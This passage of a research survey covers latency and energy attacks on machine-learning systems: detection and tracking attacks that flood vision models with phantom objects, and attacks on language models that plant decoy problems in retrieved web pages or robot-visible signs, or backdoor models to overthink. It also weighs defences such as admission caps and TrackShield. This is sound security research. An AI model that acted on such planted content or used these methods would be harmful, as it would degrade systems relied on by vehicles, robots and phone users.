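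*GateDrain* casts doubt on that conjecture. Gu and colleagues tested twelve settings of similar defences, including JPEG compression, fewer colour levels, added noise and random resizing. The best setting, strong JPEG compression, still let 85.6% of the attacked pictures reach the cloud when the attacker was unaware of the defence. They then let the attacker apply the same compression during the search but ignore it when calculating which way to change each pixel. For random defences, the attacker averaged over several random versions. At least 99.8% of the attacked pictures then reached the cloud under every setting. The defences also reduced the small model's accuracy on ordinary pictures by up to 6.1 percentage points and sent up to 7.5 percentage points more of them to the cloud. The experiments did not include *DefQ*, which could still do better.

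A limit on offloading works without recognising altered pictures. Gu and colleagues propose a scheme in which a user whose request exceeds the limit gets the small model's answer, which the device has already computed. They simulated 25 attackers who each split their requests among ten accounts.

| Limit | Delay for logged-in users | Delay for all legitimate users | Rejected offloads of legitimate anonymous users |
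|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,738 ms | 1,738 ms | 0.8% |
| Limit per account | 1,730 ms | 1,729 ms | 1.8% |
| Priority for logged-in users | 77 ms | 5,262 ms | 0.8% |
| Both, with reserved queue places | 77 ms | 1,600 ms | 2.8% |
| All of these, with a cap on anonymous offloads | 72 ms | 85 ms | 52.1% |

(Delays are 99th percentiles for requests that the cloud accepted.)

The per-account limit fails because each of the 250 accounts stays below it. Giving logged-in users priority protects them by making anonymous users wait even longer. Only the overall cap shortens the delay for both groups, by rejecting about half of the anonymous users' offloads.

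The attackers offload 25 pictures per second and the 13 legitimate anonymous users about 6, but the cap admits only about 15 of these 31. Since the cap treats both groups alike, it rejects roughly half of each group's pictures. In a similar test, a looser cap of 32 per second rejected only about 3% of legitimate anonymous offloads, but the delay for all legitimate users rose back to about 1.5 seconds.

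Users whose requests fail get a quick but less accurate answer. Gu and colleagues estimate that the strictest scheme lowers accuracy across all legitimate users from 89.7% to 85.5%. That drop may be acceptable for sorting photographs, but a device that relies on the cloud for its hardest pictures would lose that help during an attack.

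## Sensor inputs that overload object detectors and trackers

Attacks on early exits can at worst make a network run all its layers. In camera systems on vehicles, drones and robots, an attacker can also target the conventional software that runs after the network. This software removes duplicate detections and matches the rest to objects from earlier frames. It takes longer when the network reports more objects, so an attacker can slow it by making the network report thousands that do not exist.

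### From candidate boxes to detected objects

An object detector such as YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, proposes candidate boxes for each image. A candidate has a position, a size, a confidence score and a probability for each class, such as "car" or "person". The network usually proposes several overlapping boxes for the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates in four steps:

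1. It discards candidates with low confidence.
2. It sorts the rest by confidence.
3. It calculates how much each pair of boxes overlaps.
4. It keeps the most confident box and deletes every box that overlaps it too much, then does the same with the most confident box left.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures the overlap between two boxes as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes measure 10 by 10 and one sits 2 units to the right of the other, they share 80 square units and together cover 120, so their IoU is 0.67. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, non-maximum suppression (NMS) deletes the box with the lower confidence score.

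The third step is the main weakness, because *n* candidates form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Increasing the number of candidates from 100 to 20,000 increases the number of comparisons NMS makes from 4,950 to 199,990,000, or about 40,000-fold.

The running time grows much less than that, because a GPU makes many comparisons at once and fixed overheads dominate when there are few boxes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, timed NMS on a Jetson NX, a small Nvidia computer for robots and cameras, and approximated the result as

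$$T_{\text{NMS}} \approx \begin{cases} T_{\text{base}} & \text{if } C \le N \\ \alpha C^2 & \text{if } C > N \end{cases}$$

*C* is the number of candidates entering NMS, and *T*<sub>base</sub>, *N* and *α* depend mainly on the hardware. The number of boxes that survive affects the running time much less than *C* does. NMS took about twice as long when every box survived as when all the boxes were identical, while adding candidates increased its running time up to twentyfold.

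### Flooding NMS with false objects

*Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi and colleagues, 2022) computes a single faint pattern that adds false ("phantom") objects to any image while the detector still finds the original ones. The search for the pattern raises the confidence of false candidates so that they pass the first step of non-maximum suppression (NMS), and shrinks their boxes so that fewer overlap. It also penalises changes to the original detections.

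Chen and colleagues concluded from their timings that an attacker needs only the first of these goals, raising confidence. Their attack, Overload, leaves out the compute-intensive overlap calculations. It also divides the image into a grid and concentrates on cells that still contain few objects.

Tests of the attack used 1,000 photographs and two small detectors, YOLOv5s and YOLOv5n. On the Jetson NX, YOLOv5s ordinarily took a median of 16.4 milliseconds per image, including NMS. Under attack it took roughly 213 milliseconds, about 13 times as long. At 30 frames per second, six more frames would arrive in that time. YOLOv5n ordinarily took 11.5 milliseconds and took about 11 times as long under attack.

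YOLOv5 can propose at most 25,200 candidates at the image size used in the test. Against YOLOv5s, the attack produced more than 20,000 on over 90% of the images. On those images, an attack that produced all 25,200 would make non-maximum suppression (NMS) take at most about 1.6 times as long, assuming NMS time grows with the square of the number of candidates.

These were early measurements on real edge hardware, but the attack was digital, as Chen and colleagues edited the image files directly. They also had full access to the model, an assumption they call seemingly impractical.

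Flooding a detector can also hide the real objects. Gu and colleagues describe Groundswell, an attack on YOLOv5s that they measured on desktop graphics cards. Its most aggressive version raised the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000 and the total time from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, but the detector then found only 18% of the original objects. A version that preserved 64% of them took 24.0 milliseconds. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed may therefore have to accept a smaller delay.

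### A re-test that found little practical effect

In *Latency NMS Attacks*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2025) doubted that such slowdowns occur in realistic deployments. They built a framework called EVADE to test the four NMS attacks with public code, including Phantom Sponges and Overload. Gu and colleagues report that the tests covered seven hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, three file formats for installing a model on a device, and models compressed to eight-bit numbers.

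The attacks did not carry over to other YOLO versions, or even to other sizes of the same version. Fixed patterns also failed on images from a different dataset, even when both datasets showed road traffic. Changing the file format did not stop the attacks, and Overload also worked on compressed models.

An attacker therefore has to know which detector the device runs, but not how the developer packaged it. This requirement is easier to meet at the edge, where models are easier to obtain. There is also some evidence that false objects created for one detector can transfer to others. *Steal Now and Attack Later*, mentioned in the survey by Gu and colleagues, created false objects on several common detectors and on Google's Vision service without knowledge of the models, for less than a dollar per image. Those tests did not measure latency on a deployed device.

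Monteuuis and colleagues reached their conclusion about hardware by calculation. They timed NMS on each platform with artificial candidates, then compared the number of candidates needed to exceed an application's time budget with the number each detector could produce. From this comparison, they concluded that NMS on a GPU stays within budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds. On an ordinary processor, YOLOv5 could take two seconds because it can propose about 25,000 candidates, while YOLOv8 can propose only about 8,000 and stayed below 500 milliseconds.

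They conclude in their abstract that "in their current form, NMS latency attacks are just fantasy", but this depends heavily on the time allowed per frame. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) report in *Can't Slow me Down* that latency attacks reduced a Jetson Orin NX to 13 frames per second, or about 77 milliseconds per frame. This is within a limit of 100 milliseconds but more than twice the 33 milliseconds available at 30 frames per second.

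The 213 milliseconds measured on the older Jetson NX exceed even a 100-millisecond budget, which doesn't fit the conclusion. According to the survey, this may be because the slowdown depends on the image resolution, confidence threshold, candidate limit and NMS implementation, which the original evaluations didn't specify. To find out whether a product is vulnerable, a developer would have to test it with its own settings.

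### Admission caps and emission caps

The main defence in the EVADE tests lowers the *max_det* setting, which limits how many detections leave NMS. The four attacks produced between 152 and 300 detections when the limit was 300, and between 6 and 8 when it was 10. Ordinary images produced 5 with the limit at 10. The lower limit would keep the count to 10 or fewer under any attack, so these results are weak evidence that the defence removes nearly all the phantoms.

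Limiting the number of boxes that non-maximum suppression (NMS) passes on doesn't shorten NMS, because the software applies the limit after comparing the candidates. Given 20,000 candidates, NMS makes about 200 million comparisons whether it then passes on 300 boxes or 10.

Gu and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of limit. An admission cap limits the items that enter an expensive step, which bounds the work of that step. An emission cap limits the results that leave a step, which bounds the work of the next one. For NMS, *max_det* is an emission cap. An admission cap of 1,000 candidates would limit NMS to 499,500 comparisons, about a four-hundredth of the number for 20,000. (Limits on a language model's tokens and an agent's tool calls apply the same idea to other kinds of work.)

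The NMS software that comes with many YOLO models already has a cap, *max_nms*, on how many candidate boxes it admits. The default of 30,000 is more than YOLOv5 or YOLOv8 can propose, so it never takes effect.

A lower admission cap guarantees less work, but the output can still be wrong because the software keeps the most confident candidates, so confident phantoms can displace real objects. Wang and colleagues also object that developers would struggle to choose the cap. A high cap still admits many phantoms, while a low one rejects real objects in crowded scenes, which is a serious problem for a camera that counts people or monitors traffic.

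### How false objects accumulate in a tracker

An emission cap on the detector does help the tracker, which receives the detections that NMS leaves. Many real-time trackers repeat these steps for every frame:

1. They predict where each known object, or track, should be now, often by assuming that it keeps its speed and direction.
2. They score how well each new detection fits each prediction, and find the best overall matching.
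3. They update the matched tracks, start new tracks for unmatched detections, and delete tracks that have gone unmatched for too many frames.

With *M* tracks and *N* detections, the second step fills a table of *M* × *N* scores, or 300 scores for 20 tracks and 15 detections. Finding the best matching can then take time proportional to the cube of the larger of *M* and *N*, depending on the algorithm.

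False detections increase *N* immediately and can increase *M* for many frames afterwards, because trackers keep tracks of objects that disappear from view. The trackers in the *TrackFlood* experiments keep unmatched tracks for 30 frames, which is one second of video at 30 frames per second. If an attack adds 100 phantoms to every frame, in positions that don't match earlier ones, up to 3,000 false tracks can accumulate in that second. The table then grows from 300 scores to about 350,000, even though each frame contains only 115 detections.

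A tracker that receives at most *D* detections per frame and keeps unmatched tracks for *R* frames can accumulate roughly *R* × *D* tracks. With the default limit of 300 detections and *R* = 30, this is 9,000 tracks. Gu and colleagues note that SlowTrack, the attack by Ma and colleagues, still worked when the detector could pass on at most 500 detections per frame.

### SlowTrack in a simulator and on a Jetson

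Ma and colleagues designed SlowTrack to attack the whole camera pipeline because slowing only the detector may have little effect on driving. SlowTrack caused crashes in about 95% of tests in which Baidu's Apollo driving software controlled a virtual car in the LGSVL simulator. In these tests, the attacker altered digital images and had full knowledge of the model. Ma and colleagues say it is unclear whether SlowTrack works in the physical world.

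A later test measured the slowdown on an edge computer. Gu and colleagues report these averages for a Jetson AGX Orin running the detector YOLOX-S and a common tracker, ByteTrack:

| Measure | Ordinary video | Under SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks in memory | 20.5 | 1,677.7 |
| Tracking time per frame | 3.27 ms | 139.90 ms |
| Tracking accuracy (MOTA) | 57.19 | 1.08 |

Tracking slowed by a factor of about 43, roughly a tenth of the average slowdown in the original paper. This still added 137 milliseconds per frame, far more than the spare time in a system with a 50-millisecond deadline.

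A perfect multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) score is 100, and missed objects, false objects and mistaken identities lower it. A score of 1 means that the tracker's output is almost useless, so on this system SlowTrack makes the tracker inaccurate as well as slow. A vehicle on the road can't calculate its own MOTA, because that requires knowing where all the real objects are, but it could more easily detect a sudden jump to 1,700 tracked objects.

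### Detectors without NMS

Some newer detectors do not use NMS. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 are trained to propose one box per object, and RT-DETR makes 300 predictions for every image. These networks do the same amount of computation however many objects they report.

In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues tested whether this makes the whole pipeline safe, and found that the attack can simply move to the tracker. Their attack tries to raise as many predictions as possible above the detector's confidence threshold of 0.25. Like the count of non-zero activations in sponge poisoning, the number of detections changes in jumps and gives a search no slope to follow. For the two YOLO models, a prediction with confidence *c* therefore contributes

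$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-50(c-0.25)}}$$

This is 0.38 for a confidence of 0.24, 0.62 for 0.26, and almost exactly 1 for 0.90. For RT-DETR, the attack instead pushes every prediction's confidence towards a value above the threshold. In both versions, the search also rewards boxes that lie far apart, because each of them starts its own track, while boxes in nearly the same place may become one track.

Gu and colleagues used driving videos to prepare one fixed pattern for each combination of detector and strength, then applied it to 593 frames they had not used to prepare it. They ran all timing tests on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors' own running time stayed within 1% of normal.

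The table shows the combined slowdown of the detector and tracker, and the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline. The attack strength is the largest change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Detector | Tracker | Strength 8 | Strength 16 | Strength 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10 | ByteTrack | 1.47 times, 0% late | 2.59 times, 0% late | 6.90 times, 62% late |
| YOLOv10 | OC-SORT | 2.11 times, 0% late | 4.37 times, 17% late | 13.54 times, 100% late |
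| YOLO26 | ByteTrack | 1.18 times, 0% late | 3.08 times, 0% late | 3.10 times, 0% late |
| YOLO26 | OC-SORT | 1.37 times, 0% late | 5.17 times, 69% late | 5.09 times, 72% late |
| RT-DETR | ByteTrack | 1.09 times, 0% late | 1.41 times, 0% late | 1.90 times, 26% late |
| RT-DETR | OC-SORT | 1.11 times, 0% late | 1.51 times, 14% late | 2.19 times, 78% late |

None of these systems missed a deadline at strength 8, a common choice for changes that people can't see. At strength 32, which Gu and colleagues treat as a stress test, YOLOv10 with OC-SORT was the only system in this table to miss every deadline, and YOLO26 with ByteTrack missed none.

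At strength 32, RT-DETR with ByteTrack slowed by a factor of 1.9 and missed 26% of its deadlines, while YOLO26 with the same tracker slowed by a factor of 3.1 and missed none. RT-DETR's network takes longer on every frame, which leaves the tracker less time before the deadline.

A stronger pattern doesn't always produce many more phantoms. Raising the strength from 16 to 32 increased detections per frame from 65 to 238 with YOLOv10 but only from 88 to 98 with YOLO26, which explains why YOLO26 hardly slowed any further.

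Another tracker, BoT-SORT, did miss deadlines at strength 8. With YOLOv10 as the detector, 12% of its frames were late. But 7% were already late at strength 4, when the attack slowed the pipeline by only 1%. BoT-SORT spends much of its time correcting for the camera's movement, which doesn't depend on the number of detections. With this correction switched off, it missed no deadlines at strength 8.

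The attack slowed tracking more in crowded scenes. At strength 8, it slowed tracking by a factor of 1.9 to 3.5 in the most crowded video and 1.1 to 1.7 in the sparsest, depending on the detector.

These attacks were also digital and required full knowledge of the detector. An attacker could deliver them through a compromised camera driver, for example. Many of the phantom objects belonged to classes irrelevant to driving, such as chairs, umbrellas and a dining table. A vehicle that discards such classes before tracking would avoid part of the extra work, but Gu and colleagues did not test an attack restricted to vehicles and people.

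### Projected patterns

A digital attack can set every pixel exactly, but changes in distance, angle and lighting distort a physical pattern before it reaches the detector. *SlowPerception* (2024) tested a physical attack by projecting patterns into driving environments with an ordinary 1080p projector and filming them from the viewpoint of a vehicle driving normally, slowing down or turning.

Processing these recordings took an average of 2.5 seconds, with an average of 1,918 tracks in memory, across several perception systems and types of hardware. The delay was shorter than with digital images. The projections and recordings were real, but the 97% collision rate that Gu and colleagues cite from the same work comes from a simulator.

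Muller, Song and colleagues also used projected light in *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*. Their attack, DetStorm, prepares patterns against several variants of NMS. According to the survey, it increased the number of detected objects by 506% on average and caused delays of up to 8.1 seconds. The delays were measured on target hardware, according to the survey, but not necessarily in the same on-road experiment as the physical projection.

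EVADE did not cover DetStorm because DetStorm's code was not public. Monteuuis and colleagues argue that the attack inherits the weaknesses of Phantom Sponges, but they did not measure this. Monteuuis and Petit also co-authored DetStorm, so some of the same people contributed to both the research most sceptical of NMS attacks and some of the strongest evidence for a physical one.

Both projector attacks require the attacker to set up equipment near the vehicle's route and aim it at a suitable surface. Bright daylight would probably weaken the pattern. Groundswell proposes a sticker on the lens, which would avoid this problem, but its evaluation was entirely digital and did not optimise the patterns for physical use.

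### Laser scanners and messages between vehicles

LiDAR scanners use lasers to measure distances to surrounding surfaces and produce a cloud of points. Software usually groups the points before a network detects objects in them. This step is difficult to attack because small changes in the points can change the grouping suddenly. SlowLiDAR, described in a survey by Gu and colleagues, replaces the step with smooth approximations while it searches for an attack. It increased the running time of six LiDAR detection systems. The survey classifies the test as digital, so the result doesn't show that an attacker could produce the altered scans with real lasers or objects.

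Some experimental vehicles share what their sensors detect so that each can see around corners or past a lorry. In CP-FREEZER, a malicious vehicle alters its messages so that the receiving vehicle's computer takes as long as possible to combine them. Gu and colleagues report that this raised latency more than ninetyfold, to over three seconds per frame, and succeeded in every trial on a real vehicle testbed. The survey defines such a testbed as a closed physical system, which is a stronger test than a simulator but does not include ordinary traffic.

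Messages suit this kind of attack better than projected light because the attacker controls the numbers that reach the victim's software, so glare or viewing angle can't spoil a calculated perturbation. However, the attacker must be able to send messages that the victim accepts.

An attacker can also slow NMS by changing the detector's stored parameters, without altering any sensor input or message. In one attack that the survey describes, flipping 31 bits of these parameters increased latency by up to 71.6 milliseconds on the target hardware. The attack exploits Rowhammer, a weakness that lets a program change memory cells by repeatedly accessing nearby ones.

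### Training a detector to ignore phantoms

Wang and colleagues try to stop the detector from proposing phantoms. Their method, called Underload, first works out how many candidates a device can process in time. The time for NMS has to fit into what remains after the network has run:

$$\alpha\frac{C^2}{S} + \beta\frac{C}{B} < T - T_{\text{network}}$$

*C* is the number of candidates, *S* is how fast the GPU calculates overlaps, *B* is the bandwidth between the GPU and the main processor, *T* is the time allowed per frame, and *α* and *β* are scaling factors. The first term matters most on small Jetson computers because their GPUs have few cores, while on desktop cards, moving data between the GPU and the main processor takes most of the time.

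Suppose the network uses 20 of the 33.3 milliseconds available, leaving 13.3 milliseconds for NMS, and NMS takes 53.2 milliseconds for 10,000 candidates. If overlap calculations take up most of that time, half as many candidates take about a quarter of the time, or 13.3 milliseconds. The limit is therefore about 5,000 candidates.

Underload trains the detector on attacked images to not report phantom objects. Wang and colleagues found that attacks create phantoms more easily in the background than on real objects, so the training gives the background extra weight. On a Jetson Orin NX under attack, this training raised the detector's speed from 13 to 43 frames per second.

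The training slightly reduces accuracy on ordinary images. Wang and colleagues call this a reasonable balance and report a smaller loss than with two earlier defences. Developers must also retrain the detector, which may be difficult for a device already in use. Unlike an admission cap, the training does not guarantee a maximum number of candidates, and a new attack might exceed the budget.

### Limiting the tracker's work

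In *TrackFlood*, Gu and colleagues tested a cap that passes only the most confident detections in each frame from the detector to ByteTrack. It serves as both an emission cap for the detector and an admission cap for the tracker. The table shows its effect at strength 8, measured in separate runs from those in the earlier table.

| Detector | Limit per frame | Detections kept on ordinary video | Slowdown under attack |
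|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR | None | 100% | 1.08 times |
| RT-DETR | 20 | 70% | 1.06 times |
| RT-DETR | 10 | 42% | 1.01 times |
| YOLO26 | None | 100% | 1.17 times |
| YOLO26 | 10 | 95% | 1.10 times |
| YOLO26 | 5 | 67% | 1.03 times |

The strict limits are hard to justify at this attack strength. RT-DETR loses 58% of its ordinary detections, even when there is no attack, to prevent an 8% slowdown that caused no missed deadlines. A limit of 10 for YOLO26 removes a much smaller share of detections because it usually reports only about six objects per frame. Limits might be more useful against stronger attacks that do cause missed deadlines, but the table doesn't cover those.

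Gu and colleagues counted detections but did not measure whether the tracker still followed the right objects. An attacker who knows the limit could try to give the phantoms higher confidence than the real objects, and the tracker would then finish on time but with the wrong detections. Phantoms can still accumulate in the tracker's memory.

TrackShield counters this accumulation inside the tracker. When its monitor detects an unusual load, TrackShield limits how many new tracks can start in each frame and removes tracks that are young or have matched poorly. Separate caps limit how many tracks and detections enter each stage of matching. Gu and colleagues keep these caps on at all times, so the matching work stays bounded even if the monitor misses the attack.

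Gu and colleagues report that, on the Jetson AGX Orin, the TrackShield defence reduced tracking time under the SlowTrack attack from 139.90 to 6.27 milliseconds, about twice the ordinary 3.27. The 99th-percentile latency of the whole pipeline fell from 190.9 to 48.8 milliseconds, just inside the 50-millisecond deadline. On ordinary video, the defence lowered multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA) by 1.06 points.

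*TrackFlood* and *TrackShield* share four authors, and Gu is also the lead author of the survey. Overlapping teams therefore produced the Jetson measurements of SlowTrack, the defence against it and the survey's account of both. An independent test would be especially useful for the 48.8-millisecond result, which leaves a margin of only 1.2 milliseconds.

TrackShield keeps the tracker fast under attack but does not fully restore its accuracy, because the detector still supplies false objects. A vehicle therefore still needs a way to recognise unreliable results that arrive on time, since a fallback that reacts only to late results would not start.

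## Inputs that make language and vision-language models write more

Phantom objects slow a camera system because later software has to process each one. With a language model, writing the output takes most of the time and energy, because the device runs the model again for every piece of text it adds. An attacker can therefore raise energy use and latency by making the answer longer.

### How a model writes and stops

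A language model handles a request in two phases. It first processes the prompt, which includes the user's question, any document the agent has retrieved and, in a vision-language model (VLM), the picture, all as tokens. The chip can work on many of these tokens at once.

The model then generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. These steps can't run in parallel because each one needs the token from the previous step.

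One entry in the vocabulary is the end-of-sequence token. Generation stops when the software picks this token or when the answer reaches the output limit, a maximum number of tokens set by the developer. If the prompt takes *T*<sub>prompt</sub>, each output token takes *t*, and the answer has *N* tokens, then

$$T = T_{\text{prompt}} + Nt$$

Suppose a phone processes a prompt in 2 seconds and then generates 10 tokens per second, about the speed of the Galaxy S24 Ultra in the earlier benchmark. A 50-token answer takes 7 seconds, and a 500-token answer takes 52. The long answer would probably take somewhat longer in practice, because each new token takes more computation as the text grows and the phone slows down as it heats up.

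The output limit *G* sets the largest factor by which an attack can lengthen the delay for a given prompt:

$$A_{\max} = \frac{T_{\text{prompt}} + Gt}{T_{\text{prompt}} + Nt}$$

The table applies this to the same phone.

| Ordinary answer | Limit of 100 tokens | Limit of 500 tokens | Limit of 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens, 4 seconds | 3.0 times | 13 times | 25.5 times |
| 50 tokens, 7 seconds | 1.7 times | 7.4 times | 14.6 times |
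| 200 tokens, 22 seconds | Cuts off the ordinary answer | 2.4 times | 4.6 times |

The largest factors occur where answers are normally short but the limit is high.

To get near the limit, an attacker can make the end-of-sequence token less likely. As a simplification, suppose this token has the same probability *p* at every step. The average length is then

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^G}{p}$$

If a model has a 1% chance of producing the end-of-sequence token at each step and a limit of 500 tokens, its average answer has 99 tokens. If an attack lowers that chance to 0.1%, the average rises to 394. In a real model, the probability is close to zero in the middle of a sentence and rises sharply when the answer is complete. An attacker therefore has to suppress the token when the answer is complete or keep the answer from reaching a natural end.

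### One extra letter in a translation

*NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) attacks translation models with inputs that make them write more. In its opening example, a German-to-English model took 0.876 seconds to translate a sentence. With the letter "b" inserted into one word, the translation took 20.382 seconds, about 23 times as long.

Their search repeats three steps:

1. It uses the model's weights to find the word with the most influence on two things: the probability of the end-of-sequence token and the probabilities of the tokens in the current translation.
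2. It creates variants of the sentence by inserting a character into that word or replacing the word with another.
3. It translates all the variants and keeps the one with the longest output.

Lowering the probabilities of the current tokens pushes the translation away from its original output, which would have ended naturally. An extended version of the paper also covers attackers without the model's weights, who can find the influential word by deleting one word at a time and observing how the output length changes.

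Changing a single character or token in a sentence made three public translation systems 1.9 to 32.5 times slower on a CPU and 1.8 to 20.5 times slower on a GPU. In a case study on real mobile devices, the altered sentences drained more than 30 times as much battery power as ordinary ones.

That factor is large partly because ordinary translations are short. In the earlier iPhone benchmark, about 16,000 tokens used 5% of the charge. At that rate, a 512-token translation would use less than 0.2%. The benchmark ran a different kind of model, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that an attacker would need the phone to translate hundreds of crafted sentences to empty the battery.

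Chen and colleagues also checked the settings of 1,455 public translation models, and 1,370 of them had a maximum output length between 500 and 600 tokens. None of the configuration files they collected set a time limit. In a large collection of United Nations documents, half of the French-to-English translations had 24 tokens or fewer. A limit of 512 tokens would allow a 24-token translation to become 21 times as long, and a 17-token one 30 times as long.

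They reject a small limit because the length of a correct translation varies so much. A limit of 42 tokens, for example, would cut short about half of the Chinese-to-Russian translations in the same collection. But this doesn't justify a limit of 512, because the longest of those translations had 180 tokens. A limit of 200 would have worked without cutting any of them short, and it would have lowered the largest possible increase in the length of a 42-token translation from a factor of 12 to a factor of 5. An app that translates whole paragraphs at once would need a higher limit.

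### Pictures that lengthen the answer

An attacker can make a vision-language model write more by altering the picture and leaving the question unchanged. In *Verbose Images* (2024), Gao and colleagues used the model's weights to calculate faint changes to a picture that delay the end-of-sequence token. *ChronoPatch* achieves a similar effect without the weights.

It evolves a pool of 100 patterns of small patches, which cover at most 5% of the picture, and keeps those that produce the longest replies. Once a pattern works well, a second search makes it fainter and checks that the reply stays long.

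The table shows average results on 1,000 photographs. The ordinary lengths are calculated from the reported increases.

| Model | Ordinary reply | Attacked reply | Output limit | Latency, *ChronoPatch* | Latency, *Verbose Images* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | About 20 tokens | 30 tokens | 512 tokens | 1.48 times | 1.05 times |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 128 tokens | 185 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 1.47 times | 1.54 times |
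| Qwen3-VL-8B | 403 tokens | 938 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 2.42 times | 1.84 times |
| InternVL3-8B | 244 tokens | 1,022 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 3.93 times | 1.68 times |

Under attack, InternVL3's replies were on average only two tokens short of the limit, so the limit largely determined how much they grew. With a limit of 300 tokens, they could have reached only 1.2 times their usual length. A high limit does not guarantee a large increase, however. BLIP-Large had room to write 25 times as much as usual, but its replies grew by only about half.

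The comparison may understate what *Verbose Images* can do, because the attack normally changes the whole picture but was confined to the same small area in the experiment.

A simple search can often find a suitable patch. On Qwen3-VL-8B, plain random search found patches that made the model reach its output limit for 63% of pictures. The full first stage raised this to 96%, with an average of 961 attempts. But each search works for only one picture, so the method suits an attacker who emails a prepared image better than one who wants to disturb live video.

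The longer replies often consist of repetition. On InternVL3, the share of four-token sequences that repeated an earlier one rose from 8% to 66%. In *LoopLLM*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use text prompts to cause such loops deliberately. They argue that suppressing the end-of-sequence token becomes harder as the output grows, whereas once a model enters a loop, each next token is nearly certain and the output continues to the limit. Across 12 open and 2 commercial models, their prompts led to outputs over 90% of the maximum length, compared with 20% for earlier methods.

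Defenders can also look for repetition. In the *ChronoPatch* experiments, a penalty that makes a model less likely to reuse tokens shortened the attacked replies by 45% on Qwen3-VL and 66% on InternVL3. However, it also changed 94 of 100 replies to ordinary pictures on Qwen3-VL and 51 of 100 on InternVL3. Stopping generation when recent text became too repetitive shortened the attacked replies by 27% and 36%, respectively. Neither defence would catch an attack that gives the model something new to write about.

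### Decoy problems in retrieved text

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and many products hide this text from the user. OverThink, an attack by Kumar and colleagues (2025), lengthens this hidden reasoning. According to *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, the attacker places harmless-looking reasoning problems in outside material that the model reads.

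For example, a phone's owner asks when a shop closes, and the assistant opens a web page that also contains an unrelated puzzle. The model works through the puzzle before it reports the closing time. It normally writes 200 tokens of reasoning and a 50-token answer, but the puzzle adds 2,000 tokens of reasoning. On the phone from the earlier example, the delay rises from 27 seconds to 227, although the owner may see the same answer.

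A limit on the visible answer would not shorten this delay, so the limit has to include the hidden tokens too. Gu and colleagues cite a report in which one innocuous-looking prompt triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. The same phone would take more than half an hour to generate 20,000 tokens.

### Signs in front of robot cameras

A robot can receive a similar text through its camera, because vision-language models read signs, posters and screens. *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks*, published in July 2026, looked for readable signs that make a model write at length before it chooses an action. The search had three stages:

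1. A language model wrote candidate sentences of kinds that tend to call for long reasoning, such as calculations and moral dilemmas. The researchers inserted these into pictures of road scenes, measured how much longer the replies became, and identified words that often appear near the start of long replies.
2. A genetic search took the most effective sentences apart and recombined the parts. To save time, it generated only the first 32 tokens of most replies and scored them using the list of words. It ran the five most promising candidates of each generation in full.
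3. The researchers tested the four best signs on 3,000 road scenes that they had not used in the search.

The second-stage score was a useful but imperfect predictor of the full delay. Its rank correlation with measured latency was 0.73, where 1 would mean it ranked all the candidates correctly.

In the final stage, the researchers tested three models and repeated every measurement three times. The table gives latency relative to the same scene without the added text. "Unrelated text" is an ordinary paragraph in the same position, which they tested on 100 scenes.

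| Model | Four signs, inserted digitally | Printed sign | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL | 1.15 to 2.24 times | 4.74 times | 0.97 times |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.81 to 3.11 times | 2.06 times | 1.04 times |
| Gemma3-27B | 2.25 to 6.96 times | 2.03 times | 1.01 times |

The delay therefore depends on the request on the sign, not just on the presence of extra text. On the 3,000 scenes, the largest average slowdown was a factor of 6.96, for Gemma3, the model that the researchers had used to find the signs. The signs slowed the other two models by an average factor of at most 3.11. The results also vary greatly between scenes. In the separate test on 100 scenes, one sign slowed Gemma3 by a factor of 16.75, compared with at most 6.96 for any sign on the full set.

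Problems written for OverThink worked poorly as signs on Kimi-VL and Qwen3-VL, where they changed latency by at most 12%, but they raised latency on Gemma3 by a factor of 2.4 to 3.8. An attack that works through a web page may therefore fail when the model sees it through a camera.

For the printed test, the researchers put an A3 sign about 1.9 metres from a camera mounted on a small robotic vehicle. The camera captured the sign through a real lens under real lighting, which makes the test stronger evidence than one using an edited image file. But the test used a static office scene, and the models ran on A100 data-centre chips. The study did not set a deadline or measure whether a robot missed one.

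Attackers are unlikely to use this attack to make a car miss a braking deadline, because the model is too slow for emergency braking even without an attack. In one example, the model took 8.2 seconds to write 115 tokens about a scene with unrelated text, and 47.7 seconds to write 714 tokens about the same scene with a malicious sign. A car moving at 10 metres per second would travel 82 metres in the shorter time. The threat seems more realistic for slower decisions, such as a delivery robot choosing a way around a blocked pavement while simpler software prevents collisions.

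The model in these tests was told to give its decision in one sentence, so the 714-token reply also shows that asking for brevity can't replace enforcing a length limit.

The added seconds matter to a designer as well as the factors. In the slowest 5% of cases, the signs added at least 29.5 seconds on Kimi-VL, 36.7 on Gemma3 and 69.5 on Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL had the longest of these delays, although Gemma3 had the largest average factor.

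### Models altered to keep writing

An attacker can also tamper with the model itself so that it writes more. A language model normally learns when to stop from training examples that end with an end-of-sequence token. An attacker who removes that token from enough examples, or supplies very long answers, can teach the model to continue past the natural end. Other poisoned models behave normally until a trigger appears in the input. BadThink and BadReasoner, both from 2025, use such triggers to make reasoning models overthink.

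Altering a model's memory can have a similar effect without any training. Gu and colleagues report that attackers can flip bits in a finished model to interfere with its end-of-sequence behaviour. The model scores every possible next token, so a change that greatly lowers the end-of-sequence token's score could mean that token is almost never chosen. The answer would then continue until it reached the output limit or a timeout.

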